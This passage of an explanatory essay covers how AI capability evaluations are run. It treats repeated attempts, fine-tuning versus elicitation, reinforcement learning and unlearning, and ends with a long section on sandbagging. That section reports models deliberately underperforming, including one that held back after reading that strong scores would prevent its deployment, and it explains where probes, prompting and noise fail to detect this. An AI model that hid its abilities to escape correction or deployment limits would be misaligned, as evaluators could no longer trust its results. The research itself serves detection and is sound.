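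The choice of token budget also affects estimates of progress. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that a fixed budget understates some models' time horizons more than others'. The best models' horizon for an 80% success rate on hacking tasks rose from about two hours to 14 when the budget went from 2.5 to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

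In other tests, performance levels off early. When METR gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code, its time horizon barely changed. In *RubricRefine* (2026), which has models revise their work against a list of criteria, nearly all the improvement came in the first round. In *K-Bench* (2026), a test on scientific requests, seven of nine models scored lower on their longer runs, usually because the model was stuck. AISI thinks extra effort helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

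A flat performance curve shows only that more of the same method doesn't help. HealthBench scores hardly changed as single runs got longer. But when McFadyen and colleagues split the same number of tokens among ten separate runs, the share of tasks with at least one answer above a fixed quality threshold rose from 50% to 78%.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If a model has a chance p of solving a task in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the task at least once in k attempts is

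> 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For p = 2%, the chance of at least one success is 18% after ten attempts, 51% after 35 and 87% after 100. The model's ability is the same throughout, but a tester who requires at least a 50% chance of success will conclude that it can't do the task if they allow one attempt and that it can if they allow 35.

The formula applies to one task at a time. An average success rate of 2% over many tasks might mean that the model has a 2% chance on each, or that it always solves one task in fifty and never solves the rest. In the second case, the model still solves only 2% of the tasks after 100 attempts at each.

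Real benchmarks fall between these extremes. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a coding model solved 15.9% of a set of software problems on the first attempt and 56% within 250 attempts, which beat the best single-attempt system of the time. If every problem had offered the same 15.9% chance, 20 attempts would have solved 97% of them. According to *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), the share of unsolved problems in these data falls roughly in proportion to k^(−0.12), where k is the number of attempts. By that formula, about 43% of the problems remain unsolved after 250 attempts, close to the actual 44%. The model solves the easy problems early, so later attempts go to problems it has little or no chance of solving.

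Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (October 2025) looked for such tiny chances by giving GPT-5 100 more attempts at each of ten problems it had failed in all its earlier runs. GPT-5 solved none of them. A problem with a 1% chance of being solved per attempt would remain unsolved after 100 attempts 37% of the time, so the result is weak evidence about any one problem. But if all ten had offered a 1% chance, the probability of a thousand straight failures would have been about 1 in 23,000. In *CurveShift* (2026), ten attempts per problem also did not bring older models up to the level of newer ones on hard problems.

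### When one success in a hundred counts

Whether a 2% chance of success amounts to an ability depends largely on how much it costs to recognise a success. At $10 per attempt, AISI's average for runs with a limit of 50 million tokens, a success costs $500 on average. If a program can check the results, for instance by testing whether a break-in worked, checking adds little to that cost. If an expert paid $200 an hour has to spend an hour checking each attempt, the average cost rises to $10,500, and it may be cheaper to have the expert do the task.

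When successes are rare, an unreliable checker can accept more wrong answers than right ones. If each of 1,000 attempts has a 2% chance of success, about 20 will be right and 980 wrong. A checker that accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones will pass about 20 right answers and 49 wrong ones.

In *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, Naskręcki describes a language model that tried the same problem eleven times and got it right once. The answer was an exact large integer, which nobody would get by guessing, so the model evidently could reach it. But a mathematician who didn't already know the answer would have had no easy way to tell which attempt was right. By contrast, a 2% success rate on questions with four options would not be evidence of ability, because guessing gets 25%.

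McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if at least one of a model's answers was right, even when the model had no way of knowing which one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered scores on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, answering repeatedly added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when it didn't. The higher figure is realistic for someone who can check answers, as a hacker often can, but too high for someone asking about an unfamiliar subject.

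Some tasks don't allow a hundred attempts. A surgeon can't repeat an operation until it succeeds, and an intruder may set off an alarm on the first try. For such work, the number of tasks a model solves on every attempt is more useful, and *CUA-SWE* (2026) reports it alongside the usual figures. GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of 29 game-development tasks on the first attempt and 18 within three attempts, but only ten on all three.

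### Methods that nobody would use

One might object that success with an elaborate method shows no meaningful capability if nobody would ever use that method. This is right when the method does the work itself, like a French–English dictionary in a translation test. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet, in a reply to OpenAI, ruled out scaffolds that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that any customer can switch on.

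It is risky to assume that nobody would use an expensive method. None of AISI's runs at the limit of 50 million tokens per attempt cost as much as $60. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance usually falls about tenfold a year, so a method that costs $5,000 today may cost $50 in two years. People also differ in what they will pay, and a criminal group might well spend $500 on a working break-in even though a company won't spend that much on answering a customer's email.

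GPT-3's weights did not change when people learned to put solved examples in the prompt, so it makes more sense to say that the model already had the abilities and people learned how to use them. If only methods already in use counted, GPT-3 would have gained those abilities that day. How much of a result is due to the model is a separate question. Testers can address it by reporting what they tested, as ARC Prize now does by publishing labelled results for both of its scaffolds.

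## Where bringing out an ability ends and teaching it begins

Prompts, scaffolds and repeated attempts don't change a model's weights, but fine-tuning does. If a model passes a test after fine-tuning, the training may have brought out an ability it already had or taught it a new one, so a definition of capability has to specify which kinds of training count as elicitation. It can't count all training, because then a new network with random weights would already be capable of everything it could ever learn. It can't exclude all training either, because then a model that fails a chemistry exam but passes after training on one worked example would have known no chemistry beforehand, though one example could hardly have taught it the subject.

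*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on its programming model Codex, takes a middle position. It counts a model as capable of a task if someone can get it to do the task by prompting, by altering its internals, or by fine-tuning on "a much smaller quantity of data than used in pre-training", the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It also allows any other technique that "harnesses capabilities latent in the model rather than adding new capabilities", but this assumes the distinction between latent and new capabilities that the definition should explain. "Much smaller" also allows a lot of data. If a model was pre-trained on 300 billion tokens, a thousandth of that is still enough for about 2,500 books on chemistry.

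OpenAI's own use of the definition shows how easily a prediction about fine-tuning can be treated as evidence of an existing ability. The researchers put three solved problems before each new one, and Codex wrote worse code when the solutions contained subtle bugs. Its better results with bug-free examples showed that it could write better code. To argue that Codex could also tell which kind of code the user wanted, the researchers assumed, without testing it, that a little fine-tuning would teach it to detect an instruction to write correct code.

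### Counting examples and counting bits

Examples can carry very different amounts of information, so counting them does not reliably separate bringing out an ability from teaching it. If a learner thinks 1,024 rules are equally likely and a single example rules out all but one, the learner has gained ten bits of information about the rule. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts bits of information instead of examples.

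They start from how much each correct answer surprises the model. If the model gave the answer a probability p, the surprise is −log₂ p bits, so an answer with a probability of 1/4 costs 2 bits. During the first pass through the training examples, they record the surprise at each one just before the model trains on it. From each figure they subtract the average surprise at new questions once training is over, and then they add up the differences:

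> excess description length = Σ (surprise at example i before training on it − average surprise at new examples after training)

Suppose two models start by guessing among four options, at 2 bits per answer, and end at 0.1 bits, which means about 93% confidence in the right option. The first reaches 0.1 bits after one example and has absorbed 1.9 bits. The second improves steadily over 10,000 examples and has absorbed about 9,500 bits. Both start and end with the same scores, but the first looks as if it only needed to learn which of its abilities to use.

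In experiments on real models, *Bits That Count* found that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable standard. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts trained parameters instead. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it.

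The bit count has weaknesses, some of which Donoway and colleagues point out. It depends on the training algorithm, so a different learning rate can give a different figure for the same model and data. The first bits may also encode format, such as beginning with "The answer is", so they advise scoring only the answer itself. A more basic problem is that new knowledge can take very few bits. The four-digit code to a safe contains about 13 bits, and a model can learn it from one example, but that doesn't mean the model already knew the code.

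### Comparison with learning from scratch

The safe code looks like elicitation only because the count leaves out how much a learner with no head start would need. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, include that comparison. They define the complexity of a task, C(T), as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it. C(T | θ) is the length of the shortest such program that may also use the model's weights, θ. The information that the model contains about the task is the difference:

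> I(T; θ) = C(T) − C(T | θ)

For the safe code, the program needs about 13 bits with or without the model, so the model contained no information about the code. A program that solves school mathematics problems without a model would presumably be very long, because it would have to interpret the language of the problems. With a pre-trained model, programs as small as 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, performed strongly on some of the tasks in the study. The program can be a prompt, a set of examples for fine-tuning or a set of changes to the weights, so the measure puts all three on one scale.

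This also deals with the untrained network, which could in principle learn the same tasks, but not through a small addition. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared versions of the same models with random weights, after pre-training, and after the further training that companies give a model before release. Strong performance first became possible with additions of practical size after pre-training, but getting the most out of the model typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After the further training, far shorter programs were enough.

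It is still an open question how short a program must be to count as "small". Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled cut-off and report the whole trade-off between program length and score. No one can compute the shortest program, either. Finding a short one shows that little was missing from the model, but failing to find one may only mean that the researchers searched badly. Program length also doesn't measure the difficulty of the search, so a short program might take a great deal of data and computing to find.

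Training compute seems a more practical measure, but like program length, it doesn't separate general knowledge from the ability being tested. Suppose a random network needs 1,000 hours of training to reach some score on a chemistry test, and a pre-trained model needs one. Pre-training has cut the training needed by 99.9%, but the model may not have known any chemistry. If it reads English and knows some physics, it will learn from a chemistry textbook far faster than a random network. Knowledge of English also shortens the program for almost any task set in English. A better comparison is between the pre-trained model and one that resembles it in everything except exposure to chemistry.

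### What the examples could not have taught

A tester can also look at what the model does beyond the training examples. Ten French words and their translations give almost no information about an eleventh, so a model that trains on ten and then translates thousands must have already known the rest. If a model trains on a thousand worked sums and then adds new numbers, that is weaker evidence that it could already add, because it may have learned the method from the sums. Generalisation is evidence of elicitation only when the examples were uninformative about the new material.

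Donoway and colleagues provide a way to estimate how much learning a rule should help across a set of questions. If the rule applies to a share π of the questions and saves Δ bits on each of those, learning it lowers the average surprise by about πΔ. For example, if chemistry makes up 5% of an exam and training on chemistry saves one bit on each chemistry question, the average should fall by 0.05 bits. If it falls by 0.8, the training has done more than teach chemistry. It may have brought out knowledge of the other subjects, as happened with some of the planted abilities that Greenblatt and colleagues tested. But it may also have taught a general skill such as checking one's work, so wide generalisation alone doesn't show that the training brought out existing knowledge.

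The "reasonable prompt" test of Greenblatt and colleagues follows the same idea, requiring that the prompt not supply the ability itself. In *Call for research on evaluating alignment (funding + advice available)*, Barnes had earlier proposed recognising such prompts by the fact that they add no information about the task, and so would not help a *person* do better. For example, presenting a question as a passage to complete helps some models but would not help a person. This comparison with a person can be extended to training by asking whether somebody without the skill could have learned it from the same examples.

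Whether a prompt would help a person is an imperfect test of whether it teaches the model. "Take your time and write down each step" contains no mathematics, but it helps people as well as models, so Barnes's version would exclude this harmless prompt. A computer search might also find a string of characters that means nothing to a person but gives the model information, and the test would allow it. Limiting the prompt's length at least limits how much information it can contain. Greenblatt and colleagues also acknowledge that when fine-tuning undoes a model's safety training, it is not necessarily clear whether it elicits a hidden ability or restores a lost one.

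### Abilities that a model uses but does not show

All these tests require the model to produce X itself. Barnes, who later founded METR, repeats a second criterion from the Codex paper: a model is also capable of X if it can do some other task Y and we know that it needs X to do Y. For example, a model that adds three-digit numbers correctly seems able to add single digits, even if it answers "What is 7 + 8?" badly. A model could therefore count as having an ability that no prompt or fine-tuning has brought out.

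The "we know" condition is hard to meet because testers can see from outside that the model did Y, but not how. It may have memorised the three-digit sums, or it may have used something from which X follows without ever working out X. For example, the rules of arithmetic settle whether a given 50-digit number is prime, but few people who know those rules could say whether it is. To apply the criterion, testers need either a good understanding of the model's internal processing or a strong assumption about it.

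Knowledge can also guide what a model does without being connected to what it says. A cyclist turns the handlebars towards the side on which the bicycle is falling, but many cyclists could not state the rule. If the part of a network that makes plans can use some fact and the part that answers questions cannot, training on questions may never bring the fact out. Y would then show only that the model does X internally, not that it can report the result. Such an ability is of little use to someone who wants answers, but it matters more to someone who worries that a model might outwit its overseers, because the model could use the knowledge in a plan even if every direct test failed to find it.

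### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is unusually hard to classify as either bringing out an ability or teaching one. A model tries a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely. The model's scores can rise steeply even though nobody shows it a solution.

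Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with their base models, allowing both many attempts at each problem. One of the models was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. They trained it on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and also tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, one attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, one attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
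|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training quadrupled the model's first-attempt success rate on the training problems, but slightly reduced the share it could solve within 256 attempts. On a 30-problem mathematics competition, another trained version of the model solved 19 problems. The base model could solve those 19 and four others. To rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on school problems that it rarely got right. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one attempt reached the answer by sound steps. They conclude that this kind of training makes a model use its existing abilities more often. Distillation, in which a model trains on reasoning written by a stronger model, raised the success rate at every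 number of attempts, so they regard it as real teaching.

The conclusion depends on the choice of 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues note that with astronomically many attempts, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. Calling a solution "already in the base model" therefore requires choosing how many attempts to allow. If the base model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem, it will probably fail all 256 times, and the solution will look new when training makes it common.

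Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling score over 256 attempts does not show that the model gained nothing. Training typically samples only eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight is right, the estimated chance of success is 1/8, and the chance of 256 straight failures is (7/8)²⁵⁶, or about 1 in 700 trillion, so more training on that problem can't improve its 256-attempt score. The extra training makes the model concentrate on the solutions it already produces most often, at the expense of others it may need for other problems. The last 15 of 20 passes through the training data raised the average first-attempt score on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut the average 256-attempt score from 75.2% to 70.6%.

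The totals also don't show which problems were gained and lost. Chen and colleagues followed the problems that the base model had failed 256 times, and found that training made some of them solvable, while a larger number of other problems were no longer solved. When they shifted training towards problems the model had not yet solved, its 256-attempt score on the 2025 edition of a mathematics competition rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30. On three larger benchmarks, the same method left the score within half a point of the base model's. These results refute the claim that such training *must* narrow what a model can solve, but they are only weak evidence that it adds much.

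Chen and colleagues report a stranger result from training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. The 256-attempt score rose above the base model's on both of the difficult benchmarks they report. Training could only make wrong answers less likely, because there were no right ones to reinforce. So a model can come to solve more problems without ever being trained on a correct solution. By the test of what the examples could have taught, this looks like elicitation, even though the set of solvable problems grew.

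*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves simple steps the model can already do until it can link them into chains of reasoning that were previously absent. This is plausible because errors compound over many steps. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time, so training can make a model solve problems it almost never solved before, even though it could already do every step. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that the gains are real. By contrast, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed which outputs a model favoured, but not how it internally represented errors in arithmetic reasoning.

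The overview *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a middle position: training sharpens what the base model already does and may add something near the edge of its competence. It also cites a proof that a family of these methods can make no progress if the base model can't produce any right answer. But a language model ordinarily gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so the proof rules out little without a threshold below which a probability counts as zero. The middle position fits the evidence best, at least for small models. Chen and colleagues used one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters, and they caution that larger models may behave differently.

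### How quickly forgotten abilities return

Unlearning is further training that aims to remove particular knowledge from a model, for example because it is private or dangerous. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning lowered one model's score on the target material from 78.90 to 0.00. Clever prompts, attempts to get around the model's restrictions, examples in the prompt and storing the weights at lower precision all failed to restore the score. Brief retraining raised it to 78.21, but a tester who could only write prompts would not have found the knowledge.

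Retraining also returned the model's internal activity almost to its original state. Unlearning had shifted that activity by 31.66 on a measure of distance from the original, and retraining reduced the shift to 1.04. This suggests that retraining restored the model's old way of reaching the answers rather than creating a new one.

Some relearning tests can't show whether a trace of the forgotten material remained, because they retrain the model on that same material. *BLADE* (2026) presents an unlearning method that outperformed seven others in one comparison. Both it and a rival method did worse after the researchers retrained the models once on the data they should have forgotten, but any model would learn something from that data, whether or not a trace remained. In the experiments in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), the retraining data was harmless and did not overlap with the forgotten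 text, yet the models still tended to recover that text. This is stronger evidence of a remaining trace, because the retraining data could hardly have taught them the text.

Comparing the unlearned model with one that never saw the text would settle whether retraining brings out an ability or teaches it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* says that, ideally, a model retrained without the material should not recover it from harmless data. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured his own memory in a similar way in the 1880s. He relearned lists of syllables he could no longer recite, and took the time he saved as a sign of what he had retained. If an unlearned model needs 100 examples to regain an ability and a model with filtered training data needs 10,000 to acquire it, the saving is 99%, and most of the ability was latent. If both need 100, the unlearning worked as well as filtering, and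 the retraining is teaching the ability.

A filtered model is a much better baseline than a random network because it has the same knowledge of English and general science as the unfiltered model. It is also expensive, since it requires a second pre-training run. Filters can miss relevant passages, and a model may infer missing facts from related ones, so the filtered model may have a partial head start too. Still, the timing of suppression seems to matter. Greenblatt and colleagues found that unlocking a hidden ability took two to four times as much data in small networks trained to hide it from the outset as in networks that learned to hide it later.

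### Which model did the test measure?

If a model is its weights and architecture, as Harding and Sharadin propose, fine-tuning a model M produces a different model, M′. When M′ passes a test that M failed, the score belongs to M′, and it is not obvious what the result shows about M.

At the least, the test shows that a certain short course of training turns M into a model that passes, which is a fact about M that isn't true of most networks. If a filtered model still fails after the same training, the difference in results must come from a difference between the two models before training. Without such a comparison, the result of M′ could be due as much to the training as to M.

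Strict identity also makes an odd distinction between prompting and fine-tuning. If 100 solved problems in a prompt bring out an ability, everyone credits it to M, but if fine-tuning on the same problems brings it out, under strict identity it belongs only to M′, even though the tester has supplied the same information. It seems more sensible to ask of both methods whether the examples could have taught the ability, and to credit M with whatever they could not have taught.

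M′ may also have lost abilities that M had, like the trained model that could solve only 19 of the 23 competition problems its base model could solve. Testers who fine-tune M and report the failures of M′ as limits of M can therefore underestimate M, even though fine-tuning is a stronger method than prompting.

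## Abilities withheld on purpose, by the model or by its developer

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer et al., 2024) sets two conditions for calling a low score sandbagging. The model's results must be meaningfully below its actual capabilities, and the shortfall must be strategic, meaning that the model or its developer caused it on purpose. The first condition excludes models that can't do the task, and the second excludes unintentional mistakes.

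*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) also excludes refusals made for safety reasons. A tester can see that an open refusal contains no answer to mark, whereas a sandbagging model's wrong answer looks like any other wrong answer. Lack of effort is harder to separate from sandbagging. A model that gives up early on long tasks may do the same for paying customers, in which case its low score fairly predicts what they will get. A sandbagging model, by contrast, would do better if nothing in its input suggested that a high score had consequences.

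Researchers can check for this by asking the same questions with and without such a suggestion. *Propensities Please* (2026) does this with questions about data analysis. In one condition, a note tells the model that it is taking a dangerous-capability test and that one more right answer will cause it to lose some of its abilities. If the score drops only when the note is there, the cause can't be ignorance. But the paper points out that sandbagging is measured against a capability that may be unknown. A model that held back in both conditions would show no drop.

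### Wrong answers that take knowledge

A very low score can reveal an ability. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a method from forensic neuropsychology for identifying people who fake an impairment. Someone who guesses on 100 questions with four options each will get about 25 right, and has only about a 1 in 7,300 chance of getting ten or fewer. A score that low therefore suggests that the person recognises the right answers and avoids them. Unusually tempting wrong options could also pull an honest person's score below chance, so the method needs questions without them.

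Small language models seem too clumsy at underperforming to be caught by scoring below chance. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, told three of them to underperform on 2,000 questions with ten options each. Two hardly complied. The third, Llama-3-8B, fell from 38.0% to 21.7%, still well above the 10% expected from guessing. It chose option E about half the time, even after Cacioli shuffled the options, so it was right 72.1% of the time when the correct answer was E and 4.3% when it was A. A tester could notice this pattern without access to the weights, but Cacioli warns that a more sophisticated model could choose its wrong answers by their content and leave no such pattern.

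### Abilities planted behind a password

Teun van der Weij and colleagues gave sandbagging its current definition in 2024. According to Tice and colleagues, van der Weij's group showed that prompting or fine-tuning could make language models underperform on particular tests while keeping their general performance.

To check whether a method recovers a hidden ability, researchers have to know that the ability is there. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The hidden skills included programming, mathematics, finding faults in code, and answering multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The researchers then tried to restore each skill without the password.

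Training on a single good worked solution recovered most of the hidden performance in many cases, and 512 examples were not much better than four, except on multiple-choice questions. Those needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because one letter carries far less information than a full solution. Training on examples from one subject often restored performance in the others too, even when each subject had its own password.

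Restoration failed, or was only partial, in three situations:

- **The examples were hard to imitate.** On finding faults in code, the models never reached the level they showed with the password. The gap closed when the examples came from the strong model whose answers the locked one had learned to give with the password.
- **The examples were mediocre.** Models trained on the answers of a weaker model did better than that model but often stayed far below their own hidden level, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens a conclusion of Anthropic's, which had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities after training it on examples from an earlier Claude.
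- **There were no examples.** The researchers could still reward correct attempts, but this worked only if the locked model sometimes succeeded. In one method, each round collected 640 attempts and trained the model on the best 64. If a locked model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a correct one turns up about once in 16 rounds, and the model trains almost entirely on wrong answers.

*The Elicitation Game* (Felix Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared elicitation methods on password-locked models and a version made harder to unlock. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning could still bring out the hidden abilities in that study, but steering, which alters a model's internal activity as it runs, failed on the harder version.

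### Adding noise to the weights

Fine-tuning needs suitable examples for each subject, and these take work to produce. Tice and colleagues tried a method that needs only a test with known answers. They added random numbers to a model's weights, weak at first and then stronger, and repeated the test each time. Random damage should lower the score of a model that is doing its best. In a sandbagging model, the damage may disrupt the underperformance before it destroys the ability, so that the score rises before it falls. They measured this with a ratio:

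> improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise

| Model and test | Ratio when doing its best | Ratio when holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, general knowledge | 1.06 | 1.45 |
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Phi-3-medium, school science | 1.03 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek 7B with a password lock, school mathematics | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| Mistral Large, school mathematics | 1.08 | 1.52 |

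Each test used about 100 noise strengths with five random draws and kept the best result, so even a model doing its best could get a ratio slightly above 1 by luck. A simple classifier given only the ratios was right 96.2% of the time about models it had not been trained on.

The ratio can exaggerate how much ability has returned. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so a ratio of 10.3 means that Phi-3-medium started below 10% on questions where guessing usually gives about 25%. Noise that only made its deliberate wrong answers random would have raised its score at least two and a half times without restoring any knowledge. The result is good evidence that the model was avoiding right answers, but it does not measure what the model knew.

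Mistral Large is the most interesting case because nobody told it to underperform. Its instructions were to do its best, but the files it had to open included a developer's note saying that a model that did too well in mathematics would not be deployed. It scored lower than when the note said that doing badly would prevent deployment, and adding noise raised the lower score by about half. This is a single measurement, and the researchers made sure the model read the note before every question. They adapted the scenario from one by Alexander Meinke and colleagues (2024), in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1 had underperformed.

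Noise helped much less when Taylor and colleagues later used it on models with planted abilities. Scores rose by an average of 9% on tasks where the models held back and 4% on tasks where they didn't. In models that had only been told to underperform, scores typically doubled.

### The auditing game

In most of these experiments, the researchers already knew which models were hiding abilities. Taylor and colleagues at AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI set up a game in which the testers did not know. One team prepared five models, and a second team of three or four people had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests.

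Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on purpose. Both had 70 billion parameters and imitated a Llama model with 8 billion, Cedar on most tests and Oak only on hacking challenges. To count as sandbagging, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when given its password, which showed that it had the ability. The other three models did not sandbag but had other quirks. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple sometimes switched languages in the middle of its reasoning, and Yew was a copy of the small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing.

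The detecting team saw all the test results and could compare each model with a trusted one, the same small Llama model. It had 160 person-hours in which it could not train the models, then 80 more in which it could. To win, it had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for each of the two sandbagging models and at 50% or less for each of the three honest ones, and support its accusations with clear evidence.

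| Model | What it did | Team's probability of sandbagging, without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Its best | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Held back on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Its best | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Held back on hacking | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Its best | 95% | 95% |

At first the team was right only about Oak, though it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". With training, it judged Cedar and Maple correctly but changed its mind about Oak, so it ended with two correct verdicts out of five. The rules rewarded confident answers, and Taylor and colleagues think the team probably overstated its probabilities.

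#### Reading and prompting

Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs. The team read transcripts, some with the help of other language models, and looked for implausible mistakes. One question listed possessions, including five trombones and six other musical instruments. Cedar gave the right answer, 11, with its password, but 8 without it. It counted the trombones as one item and included a line about chairs that it had just said to ignore. The small Llama model made similar mistakes and answered 6. Cedar's transcripts contained nothing suspicious, and no examination of outputs could expose an exact imitation.

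Models that were not hiding abilities also drew suspicion. An automated analysis flagged Baobab's 49.9% accuracy on hard science questions as suspicious because it was so close to half. The team suspected Yew partly because it kept repeating commands that had already failed. Yew was in effect the same model as the trusted one, but the team expected it to be more capable and took its weak performance to be deliberate.

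Prompting also misled the team. They tried worked examples and 16 other system prompts (general instructions placed before a task). There was no obvious reason for some of these, such as Bible verses, to help an honest model. But honest models often improved as much as the sandbagging ones, and Cedar improved less than Yew. Prompting did lead the team to one correct suspicion, when Oak's score on the hacking challenges rose by 8 points. In an earlier practice game, where the sandbagging was cruder and the honest models had no odd habits, black-box methods exposed one of the two sandbagging models and led to no false accusations.

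#### Looking inside

The team also used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The team trained them on true and false statements that the model processed after being told to play an honest or a dishonest character. The probes indicated deception in Cedar on many tests, and later analysis confirmed that their readings were higher when Cedar held back than when it had its password. The readings were probably the best evidence available before training, but the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

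One reason for that distrust was that the harmless verbal habits of Baobab and Oak also set off the probes, and the team had no clean way to correct for this. Maple's readings looked high until a later analysis compared them with a larger set of ordinary conversations. The probes indicated more deception when Cedar played noughts and crosses well than when it blundered, and they failed altogether with Oak.

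After the game, the researchers tried sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Some features active in the two sandbagging models seemed to concern errors and hedging. But the most active feature in the original 70-billion-parameter model during the tests concerned refusing unethical requests, although the model refused nothing. A team that saw this feature in a suspected model might well have taken it as evidence of sandbagging.

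#### One correct demonstration

Training was much more effective. For each test, the team trained the suspect model repeatedly on one correct solution from a stronger model. This raised Cedar's scores above those it got with its password. The team ran out of time to do the same for Oak on the hacking challenges, but the researchers later found that training on one demonstration would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points.

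Training raised Oak's score by 35 points, but the password that unlocked its hidden ability raised it by only 13. The other 22 points may reflect an ordinary failure of elicitation or new learning. Honest models also gained from training. Baobab's score on the science questions rose by 10 points, so the team continued to suspect it of hiding ability. On noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration. The models had learned to win during training, so their gains were not evidence of what they could do before.

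Because honest models gain as well, a large gain doesn't identify a sandbagging model. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of sandbagging models and 20% of honest ones gain at least 10 points from one demonstration. If one model in 20 is sandbagging, only about 19% of the models with such a gain are sandbagging. A tester who only wants to know what a model can do has an easier job, because the training brings out the ability regardless of why it was hidden. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend the training mainly for removing underperformance.

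The effect of a demonstration depended on which test it came from. One science solution raised Cedar's score on the hacking challenges by 17 points, but training Oak on other tests left its hacking score almost unchanged. The team also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests. This had restored planted abilities in earlier studies, including one by Hofstätter and colleagues, but here it restored none and lowered most scores.

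### The attention-head study

One demonstration is not always enough. In November 2026, Niyigaba and colleagues reported that fine-tuning recovered little from two of the password-locked models they tested. They were studying attention heads, which pass information between tokens in a language model. They first told four models to answer correctly or to underperform, and measured how closely the activity of different heads varied together. Underperformance weakened the links within groups of related heads in all four models, with each of four methods of defining the groups. Rewording the honest instructions had a smaller effect.

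The researchers then switched off the heads that had lost the most links. In every comparison, this recovered more of the suppressed performance than switching off the same number of other heads did on average. It lowered the model's score by at most 1.25 percentage points when the model was not underperforming. An extended version of the method adjusts the selected heads by training on correct examples instead of switching them off. A Mistral model told to underperform scored about 24% on general-knowledge questions. Adding noise raised this to 33%, full fine-tuning to 68%, and adjusting the selected heads to 71%.

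The researchers also used four Mistral models with planted abilities, two with ordinary password locks and two with the harder kind from *The Elicitation Game*. The table shows each model's accuracy with each method.

| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Harder lock, base | Harder lock, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying the start of the answer | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
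| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Noise | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Adjusting selected heads | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

Niyigaba and colleagues emphasise that their method recovers most of the ability in the two password-locked models, where fine-tuning and noise recover little. But putting five worked examples in the prompt did about as well on both. No method was best on all four models, and a tester who relied on fine-tuning alone would have badly underrated the two password-locked ones.

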